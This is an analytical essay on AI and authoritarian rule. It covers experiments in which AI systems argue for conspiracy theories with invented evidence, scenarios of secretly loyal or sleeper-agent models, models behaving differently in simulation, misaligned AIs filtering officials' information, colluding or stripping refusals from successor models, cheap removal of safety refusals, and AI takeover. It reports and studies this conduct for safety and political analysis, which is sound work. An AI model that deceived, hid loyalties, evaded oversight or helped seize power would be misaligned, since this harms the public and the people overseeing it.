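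Censorship that works by making information inconvenient to reach fails when people suddenly want what it blocks. During the Hong Kong protests in September 2014, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, show that the block led millions of users to get VPNs, mostly to keep up a nonpolitical habit. Once past the firewall, they joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists. VPN downloads also jumped after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, according to Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

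An AI assistant removes much of the friction in finding the other side's case, since a curious student can ask for it in one sentence in her own language. But a fluent answer also gives her less reason to look elsewhere. A government that suddenly banned a popular foreign chatbot might repeat the Instagram mistake, but one that slowed down foreign chatbots and offered a good domestic one would probably lose few users to them.

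People may also avoid the AI that would do most to broaden their views. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment where people talked with a chatbot before discussing an issue with each other. They had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their view than in the other chatbots, and thought the conversation was worse, yet it shifted their opinions more. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued their own side against an AI softened their position, though the effects were modest. If they could have chosen, many of these people would presumably have picked a more agreeable assistant.

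### Can AI argue for a falsehood as well as against it?

Consulting several AIs helps people only if accurate AIs can compete with misleading ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then chatted with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. In every experiment except the third, the researchers also allowed the AI to invent evidence. A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

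| Model | Change after arguing for the theory (points) | Change after arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage. People could not check the claims as they chatted. In the first two experiments, they rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the honest AI's and thought the misleading AI was no more biased. But very large changes of mind were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

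The effect of the misleading AI was easy to reverse. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one person's belief that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the second. In the fourth experiment, everyone had the corrective conversation, and the honest arguments kept their effect.

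A rival AI would seldom get such good conditions. The correction came within minutes, after a written notice that the first AI had probably used false claims. The correcting AI also had the full transcript, including the instructions the misleading AI had received. In ordinary life, a second AI knows only what the user tells it, and a user who is already convinced has little reason to consult one. The researchers also did not check whether the corrected beliefs lasted.

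In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model always to use accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the gain in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 but barely weakened the case against the theories. When told to promote a theory, the model failed to do so about 15% of the time, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it complied, it was less persuasive. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking each claim separately would miss much of the deception.

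OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without any such instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three companies' models usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in support of the theories were false. A company can therefore build an honest model, but it has to choose to, and whoever writes the model's instructions may be able to undo that choice.

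Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. The share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points after a chat arguing against the theory, and rose by at most 8.8 points after one arguing for it. The researchers suggest that people are careful in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. That caution favours truth in a free society, where false claims are embarrassing. Under a dictator it might favour falsehood, because a true complaint about him would be the riskier thing to post. Kuran's villagers keep quiet for that reason, and knowing that their complaints are accurate would not make them safer to voice.

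### A warning before the conversation

People might also learn to resist AI persuasion without a second AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few sentences of training. Some of their 3,208 American participants read that AI models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked about politics with an AI that tried to change their mind, usually by arguing against their existing view. One experiment covered housing policy and the other drew on 15 political questions.

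Without the warning, people's opinions moved 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning cut that change by 48%. People with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones the second time even without persuasion, and a warning cannot prevent that, so it may have blocked more than half of the persuasion itself. Adding to the warning which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

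The paper has not been peer reviewed, and participants read the warning just before a single conversation, so nobody knows whether it would still work after months with a helpful assistant. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes an AI less persuasive when it tells people something true and useful. It might, since a general warning applies to any persuader. If it does, a dictator could put the same warning on the login page of every foreign chatbot to make people less likely to believe accurate information.

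In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent use may teach people where AI goes wrong, but people who are already hard to persuade may also be more comfortable using it often.

### The pessimist's reply

Having several AIs helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs each give a misleading answer to one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all three mislead on the same question one time in a thousand. But if half of each AI's errors come from sources that all three learned from, they all mislead on about one question in twenty, and a fourth AI trained on the same sources would hardly help. There is some evidence of such overlap, since nearly all the models in the Brazilian test leaned left by default, although several companies had built them.

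People may also let one AI decide what they see from the others. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a trusted assistant will filter and summarise most of what a busy official reads. The assistant could leave out an opposing article, summarise it unfairly, or answer a request for counterarguments with the weakest ones. This is friction in Roberts's sense, except that the official believes she has already heard the other side.

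The post also gives reasons to doubt that rival AIs would expose each other. AIs with different goals might still collude, and an honest AI might not have access to the conversation in which another AI lies. If two AIs did argue in front of the official, she could come to trust one too much, distrust both, or treat the disagreement as a routine error. Officials who distrust AI would also fall behind those who rely on it, according to the post. The post offers arguments for these claims but no experiments.

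*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives another reason to doubt that the truth would win such a contest, warning that campaigns with access to the most capable AI could beat rivals with a stronger case. The conspiracy results make this plausible, since which side an AI was told to argue mattered more on average than whether that side was true. But those experiments never had two AIs argue against each other in the same conversation, so they cannot show which would win.

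The optimist does not need the truth to win every argument, however. Opposing AIs could cancel each other out, as rival campaigns may do, which would stop a ruler from moving a whole population to one belief. But rulers can also benefit from confusion. Someone who hears ten confident and contradictory accounts may decide that nobody can know what is going on and stop paying attention, which is how flooding works. Having many sources therefore protects people better from being convinced of one belief than from giving up on finding out what is true.

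### When rival sources would protect people

The Beijing experiment suggests that rival sources protect people mainly when they reach those who aren't looking for them. The number of AIs matters little if one comes with the phone, the school and the job, and using the others takes an extra step. That step can be small, since a few newsletters and quizzes were enough to change students' habits for good.

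The sources also need separate owners and separate access to facts. A ruler cannot alter an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. But the model contains no information about events after its training, so its user still needs reporters to learn about yesterday's arrests. Persuaders can also train open-weight models for their own purposes.

People are best protected when they can test a claim against their own experience. East Germans could catch state television lying about emigration partly because the people leaving were their colleagues and neighbours. The public couldn't check in this way whether an AI system is safe or should run the power grid, so they would have to rely on experts, who may be consulting the same AI.

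Corrections also have to come before the outcome is irreversible, and people have to be able to act on them. The Beijing students who learned more wanted to leave China rather than protest there. Emigrating would help little against a power that operated in every country.

A human ruler who controls a state could meet few of these conditions on purpose. He could put his own assistant in every school and make foreign ones inconvenient to use, while ignoring the few people who run their own models. This would be much harder in a country where several parties and companies own competing AIs.

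A misaligned AI would at first have no power to slow or ban its rivals, so one widely used and honest competitor could be a serious obstacle. It would have a better chance if its competitors were copies of the same model or shared its aims. The forum post recommends giving AIs with conflicting goals the access they need to catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of one AI across a government could coordinate. Governments would need to make these changes early, because officials who already depend on a single AI adviser would probably ask it whether they were necessary.

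## What changes when a ruler needs no human enforcers?

An official who takes all his advice from one AI can still refuse an order. Until now nearly all enforcers, from soldiers to censors and clerks, have been people who could also refuse, so every ruler has needed the support of some people, whatever everyone else thought of him. If machines did the enforcers' work, he could rule without that support.

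### Why rulers have depended on obedience

Around 1550, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes, two hands and one body. He answered in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that the tyrant's other eyes and hands belong to his subjects, who could bring him down simply by no longer serving him. La Boétie thought most people served out of habit, but he also described a chain of people who served for profit. Five or six have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

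David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always outnumber them and so have force on their side. He allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but the sultan still had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who guarded him, by their opinion. For Hume, opinion included the belief that a government is useful as well as the belief that it has a right to rule. He thought fear was secondary to opinion, because one man's own strength does not reach far and nobody would fear a tyrant whom nobody else obeyed.

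Hume argued that a ruler can manage with a small circle of believers if they have the weapons. So rulers have aimed a good deal of belief management at their own forces. The Bolsheviks attached political commissars to Red Army units to watch the officers and instruct the men. From August 1934, German soldiers swore an oath of obedience to Hitler by name. Syrian soldiers had to recount dreams about their leader to a visiting officer.

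The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a method. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that everything a ruler uses, including skilled staff, tax money and police, comes from people who can stop cooperating. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, among them strikes and mutiny. Brian Martin objected in a 1989 article that Sharp's picture of a ruler facing his subjects leaves out systems such as markets and bureaucracies, where no particular person gives the orders. Sharp also makes refusing to cooperate sound easier than it is, since a conscript who refuses alone may face a firing squad.

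### When soldiers have refused

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a letter in which a factory militia commander offered to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, though some militiamen reportedly stayed at home. Six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, appealed over loudspeakers for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and let the march pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

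As far as we know, nobody gave the soldiers in Leipzig a final order to shoot, though people often remember that night as the one when soldiers would not. The refusal came from officials higher up, who did not want to be responsible for a massacre and were unsure that their men would obey. A government can lose the use of its army in this way before any soldier disobeys.

In Beijing in 1989, the army obeyed. When troops first tried to enter the city in May, residents surrounded their trucks and argued with them, and the troops pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters. The government removed him, and a court-martial later sent him to prison. His army went in under other commanders on the night of 3 June, along with units from distant provinces whose men had fewer ties to the city. Estimates of the dead run from a few hundred to several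 thousand. Xu's refusal had little effect because the government could replace him within days and few other commanders followed him.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They report that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They estimated that nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times as likely to succeed if security forces defected, by refusing to obey or changing sides. Since some campaigns also succeeded without defections, this figure makes most sense as a ratio of odds. If a campaign had a 20% chance of success without defections, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying those odds by 46 would give it a 92% chance.

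The figure probably overstates how much defections cause success, because soldiers also abandon governments that already look doomed. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid fighting each other. The choice of campaigns is also a problem, because a movement that the police crush in its first week rarely grows large enough for researchers to count it. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data set omitted many campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though protesters had rioted. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded.

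These criticisms weaken the claim that protesters can win simply by converting soldiers, but they do less damage to the older claim that a ruler whose soldiers stop obeying will lose power, whatever made them stop.

### What AI workers would remove

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on human enforcers. They mean systems far beyond those of 2025, which would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber attack, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. A leader has to win over human personnel and keep them loyal, but he could have AI workers trained to obey him from the start. After a coup, he could replace even his own allies with them. He could then do without everyone in La Boétie's chain, from the five or six people at the top to the six thousand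 at the bottom.

Forethought gives three illustrations of how such loyalty might arise without anyone planning a coup:

- An AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work.
- A government buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict.
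- A popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, with instructions to prioritise his directives and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, and he goes ahead.

An AI's loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive whose staff were all AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would make its successors secretly loyal to him too. Years later the army might buy robots that pass every security test and then take part in a coup. Forethought points out that researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

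The argument necessarily rests on scenarios, and its hardest step is the transition to rule without human enforcers. Generals and civil servants would have to help replace themselves while they could still refuse. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome their caution. That is plausible for weapons, because an army that automates more slowly may lose a war, but less plausible for tax offices and courts.

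Existing systems suggest that human refusal can weaken even while people keep their jobs. A clerk who approves whatever a system flags does little to restrain the person who controls it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing or targeting, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that people still run all six, but users often failed to follow the procedures meant to keep a human in control, which made those procedures useless.

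### Ten units and one model

Suppose a ruler orders ten army units to clear a square, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the units are instead robots running copies of one AI model that also has a 5% chance of refusing, and the copies always decide alike, the chance that all ten obey is 95%.

Machines that are copies of one another are more reliable than human units only if a single refusal ruins the ruler's plan. If he needs just six of the ten units, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that five or more human units independently refuse is less than one in 10,000, while the copies would all refuse together 5% of the time.

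But human refusals are not independent. A unit that sees its neighbours lower their rifles is more likely to lower its own. Suppose that once any unit has refused, each of the others has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is still 60%, because refusal can't spread until one unit refuses. But the chance that five or more refuse rises to 31%.

| Ten units, each with a 5% chance of refusing | All ten obey | Five or more refuse |
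|---|---|---|
| Humans who refuse independently | 60% | under 0.01% |
| Humans whose refusals spread | 60% | 31% |
| Copies of one model | 95% | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows why a dictator fears contagion more than the odd disobedient officer, and why he keeps units apart and punishes the first refusal so harshly. If fear of being the only one cut each unit's chance of refusing first from 5% to 1%, all ten would obey about 90% of the time, and humans would be nearly as reliable as the copies. Beijing in 1989 was closer to this case than to Leipzig's.

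Copies of the same model might not always decide alike, because one robot's camera may show children at the front of the crowd while another's shows only smoke. But a ruler can give a model the order a thousand times in simulation, count the refusals, and change the training until they stop, which he could never do with generals. The main risk for him is that the model recognises the simulation and behaves differently when the order is real.

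### Can an AI refuse?

Some developers train their models to refuse orders of this kind. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out the values it wants its Claude models to have, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If every model behaved this way, machine soldiers might be a better safeguard than human ones, because they would not fear a firing squad and could not be bribed with a promotion.

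Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution but points to a gap. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The comparison with a soldier may therefore not apply to the models that armies use.

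Retraining is a deeper problem. The constitution ranks safety above ethics for now, and by safety it mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic says this does not require blind obedience, so Claude may decline a task, but it should not actively resist when people with proper authority stop it or change its values, even if it is confident that they are wrong. The rule makes sense because a model might have bad values without anyone knowing, and people would need retraining to fix them. But the same openness to correction would let a ruler who controlled the company train away Claude's refusals. A model that resisted him would be safer against human tyrants, but it would be more dangerous if its own values were bad.

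The constitution limits this by referring to "appropriately sanctioned" humans, and a man who has seized a company at gunpoint would not qualify. But anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it without its cooperation, and this can be cheap. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most refusals from a version of ChatGPT's underlying model with ten examples and less than $0.20 of extra training.

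If one developer's AI will not help a ruler, another's might, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. He could also mislead the model, for example by telling it that the protesters are armed. Commanders have told human soldiers the same lie, but in May 1989 the residents of Beijing could climb onto the soldiers' trucks and contradict it.

An AI's refusal is also much less likely to spread. When a unit lowers its rifles, other soldiers and the crowd can see it, so the refusal becomes common knowledge. A model's refusal may appear only in a log that the ruler's staff read. They can then change the model before anyone outside hears about the refusal, and no other copy will have a record of it.

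### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tested some of this. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 January, quoted in the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*, demanded that all AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and asked for models free of usage restrictions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its models were the first from a leading AI company to run on the government's classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and fire at targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the Pentagon's position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

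The government did more than look for another supplier. Within days of the breakdown, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government had traditionally kept that label for foreign adversaries. Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

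Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

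On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any contractor could now get the same label for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

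The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), which adds that the Pentagon feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable, but said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

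The case was still open in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The dispute is an imperfect test of whether AI can refuse a tyrant. Abiri says that the disputed limits were contract terms and that the constitution played no part. The appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic had trained into the model, but either way a company made the decision, months before anyone gave an order in the field. The government also had an ordinary reason for its demand, since any army wants equipment that works when needed. The Pentagon's fear resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties, because in both cases an outsider could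 control how a government's AI behaves.

Still, the dispute shows how a state can respond to a supplier's refusal. The government treated restrictions built into the product as a defect, and a court found this lawful. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies cannot keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Developers that want military contracts now have a commercial reason to build models that do not refuse.

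Replacing Claude took longer than punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model. Abiri recounts that in March, after the ban, the US military was still using it to help identify targets in Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to take out. A ruler who discovered on the day of a coup that his model would not help might be unable to switch in time. But the delay also weakened Anthropic's position, since the military kept using Claude during the dispute.

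The punishment did not ruin the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude") reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic had other customers and could go to court. A company in a dictatorship would probably have neither protection, and its owner might go to prison for the kind of refusal that lost Anthropic a contract.

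### Would machine guards make an autocrat safer?

Some writers think that a dictator who relied on machines would be less secure. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to the autonomous AI they build into their institutions, because processes they no longer control can take those institutions over. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his Praetorian Guard, control what news reached him. Sejanus came close to ruling in his place. An AI that managed a dictator's information and his guards would be in Sejanus's position, and would need to manipulate only one suspicious man.

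The ten-unit example supports the same conclusion. Dictators usually divide their forces so that no single commander can turn on them, as Saddam Hussein did by keeping the Republican Guard separate from the regular army. A ruler whose forces all run one model has given up that protection. If somebody corrupts the model, he loses all his forces at once. He could run five units on one model and five on an unrelated one. If each model had the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten units refuse would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that all ten obey would also fall, from 95% to about 90%. He would be less likely to lose every unit at once but would again have two separate forces to keep loyal.

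The ruler would still depend on the people who train, update and repair the models. La Boétie's six thousand subordinates might shrink to a few dozen engineers, any of whom might know how to insert a secret loyalty into the models. AI systems could eventually replace the engineers too, but then he could check them only with other AI systems.

But human subordinates are also dangerous to a ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. A dictator who replaced those insiders with AI would be trading the most common cause of such removals for a threat that nobody can yet measure. He might reasonably accept that trade. Even if he misjudged it, the population would gain little, because whoever captured the machines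 would have an army that does not refuse orders.

### When the ruler is itself an AI

A misaligned AI would start out more dependent on human obedience than any dictator. It would have no rank and no police, no one would have sworn loyalty to it, and people would not expect to take orders from it. While people still guard the data centres and operate the weapons, it would need some of them to help, either knowingly or because they thought the instructions came from someone else.

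If a human ruler replaced his enforcers with machines, a misaligned AI would no longer need human enforcers either. Forethought describes how a person might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. The generals and officials he had replaced would no longer be in a position to stop them.

An AI ruler might have less trouble with its enforcers than a human ruler who relies on machines, because it could use copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. A human has to train his goals into the machines, and the training may fail. Hume's sultan had to lead his guards by their opinion, but the copies would already share their ruler's opinions. But the copies' goals might diverge after years on different tasks, and other developers' models might have goals of their own.

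A ruler who needs no human enforcers, whether a person or a misaligned AI, would have less reason to persuade soldiers and more reason to persuade the few people who can inspect or change the models. These people include auditors, whom a misaligned AI might want to win over anyway.

AI refusal could protect people from an AI ruler as well as from a human one. A model that will not help anyone seize power illegitimately should also refuse to help another AI do so, at least if it recognises what is happening. But AI systems already do part of the work of training their successors. A misaligned AI that did most of that work could leave the refusals out of the next generation, as the chief executive does in Forethought's scenario, and the company's human managers might not find out until they needed a model that would refuse.

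## Can people resist without a visible ruler or material hardship?

In Leipzig in October 1989, officials held back their forces partly because 70,000 people were already marching. The marchers had complaints, knew that the ruling party was responsible, and knew after several Mondays of demonstrations that others would come. Theories of revolt disagree about which of these matters most, but between them they name three things people need: a grievance, someone to blame for it, and common knowledge that others will act. People might have nobody to blame if they could not see who held power over them, and no grievance if that power kept them comfortable.

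### Grievance, organisation and blame

The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr put grievance at the centre of *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He called it relative deprivation, meaning the gap between the conditions of life people feel entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. A farm labourer who expects £10,000 a year and earns it is not deprived in this sense, but a graduate who expects £40,000 and earns £20,000 is. Gurr described how the gap can open when prospects fall while expectations stay the same, when expectations rise while prospects stay the same, or when both rise for years until prospects suddenly drop.

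Since the gap depends on expectations, a ruler can narrow it by lowering them, without giving people anything. The encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation* quotes the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed that people patiently endure evils that seem inevitable but find them intolerable once they think of escaping. He used this to explain why revolutions tended to come when states were relaxing their oppression. A persuader who convinced people that no alternative existed would reverse this effect, making them resigned without having to defend the ruler.

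In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald objected that almost every society has enough discontent to supply a protest movement, so grievances cannot explain why people revolt in one year and not in another. Their theory, called resource mobilisation, holds that what changes is whether someone has the money, time and organisation to turn discontent into action. Looking back on his book in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) accepted much of this. He wrote that later research had mostly confirmed the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that the way people are organised is the immediate source of political action. But he thought Tilly had neglected how grievances and beliefs shape the organising.

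If resource mobilisation theory is right, comfort is less of a threat to resistance, because even comfortable people would have enough complaints to start from. The danger would be losing unions, churches and local parties. An AI could weaken these without attacking them, for example if people took problems at work to an assistant instead of a union representative.

People with a serious grievance may also stay quiet because they cannot tell who caused it. In Russia in the late 1990s, millions of workers went months without wages, and most of them did not protest. Managers, local officials, the central government and the state of the economy could all plausibly have been at fault. The political scientist Debra Javeline surveyed about 2,000 Russians in 1998 and found that those who could blame a specific culprit were more likely to protest than those who could not. If Javeline is right, a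 government can gain from confusion about who is responsible even when nobody believes its propaganda.

### How a quiet population turns

The third condition, common knowledge, is the subject of Timur Kuran's theory, which he illustrated with villagers who keep quiet because their neighbours do. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) sets out to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise everyone at the time. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive.

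In Kuran's model, each person has a private position x, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. She also has an estimate S of the share of people who will side publicly with the opposition. The approval she gets from a camp grows with its size, and the satisfaction of honesty shrinks with the distance between the camp's position and her own. Kuran leaves the exact curves open. If both rise in straight lines and count equally, then:

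value of siding with the government = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

value of siding with the opposition = S + x

A person changes sides when siding with the opposition is worth more to her than staying where she is. This happens when S, the share of people she expects to speak up, is greater than 1 − x, where x is how much she favours the opposition. Someone with an x of 0.7 speaks up once she expects more than 30% of people to do so. If the threat of arrest takes 0.4 off the value of siding with the opposition, she waits until she expects more than 50%.

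*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already called such a tipping point a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before a person does. Small differences in thresholds can produce very different outcomes. For example, two ports might each have ten dockworkers who all dislike their government. Each worker's threshold is the number of protesters he must hear about before he joins a protest.

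| Port | Thresholds of the ten workers | How many protest |
|---|---|---|
| First port | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| Second port | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| Second port, if nobody hears about the second protester | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |
| Second port, if nobody hears about the eighth protester | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 8 |

In the first port, the boldest worker protests alone because the next two would each join only after seeing two protesters. In the second port, one of those two is slightly braver and joins after seeing one. A third worker then joins after seeing two, and so on until nine are protesting. The last worker never joins because he would need to see ten others protesting, and there are only nine. A visitor who interviewed all twenty men the week before would hardly have noticed a difference between the ports.

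Kuran's article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, argues that people who hid their dislike of communist governments made those governments seem invincible. Likewise, if people one day live quietly under an AI, or under humans who control one, their quiet will be weak evidence of how secure that rule is.

AI could also help a ruler prevent the cascade. Censorship works best when it is early and precise, because hiding the second protester stops the revolt almost completely, while hiding the eighth makes little difference. If most people got their news from an AI assistant, it could leave one small protest out of its summaries, and no one would have to be arrested.

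The blogger and critic Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, raises two objections to this theory. One is that nobody can tell before an uprising whether a nation is content or hiding its views, so preference falsification explains revolts only after they have happened. This is a serious problem for scholars and intelligence agencies, but it would be much less serious for a ruler who could read people's private chats with AI, because he, unlike the Shah, could see roughly where the thresholds lay.

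Slee also objects to the assumption that a large protest is safer than a small one. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, because a government that can ignore a small protest cannot ignore a large one. He suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more. If so, people facing soldiers who never refuse an order would still have some reason to march, although marching would be more dangerous. Slee adds that models of this kind give only a marginal role to organisations, symbols and shared identity, and Gurr came to think that group identity was central to people's sense of injustice. A population that talked mainly to AI might lose some of that identity along with its organisations.

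### Rulers whom people could not see

Past rulers were not always visible. Hafez al-Asad's portrait hung all over Syria, but other populations lived under powerful owners they never met. The Clear Fork Valley, in the coalfields where Kentucky meets Tennessee, is a well-studied example. The American Association, a British-owned company, held most of its land and coal. The political scientist John Gaventa tried to explain in *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980) why people living in poverty on such rich land made so few demands on its owner.

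He drew on a distinction between three kinds of power. The most obvious is winning open conflicts, as when a company defeats a strike. The second is keeping a question from coming up, as when no candidate for county office will mention the company's taxes. The third, which the theorist Steven Lukes added, is getting people to want what suits the powerful. *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper on the valley, describes this third kind as elites using ideology to get the powerless to act voluntarily against their own interest. This third kind is close to what this comparison calls conviction, except that people don't need to have any opinion about the company.

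Distance helped the company because residents dealt with its local manager, while the man who controlled it, a former Lord Mayor of London, lived across an ocean. Residents also stayed quiet because many families rented their homes from the company, which made complaining risky, and because miners in the region had struck in the early 1930s and lost. In the 1970s, residents campaigned against strip mining and the low taxes on coal land, so the lack of a visible ruler seems to have delayed resistance more than it prevented it. Gaventa (2019) returned to the subject in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* and argued that outsiders who see only conservative politics in Appalachia overlook a long history of resistance there.

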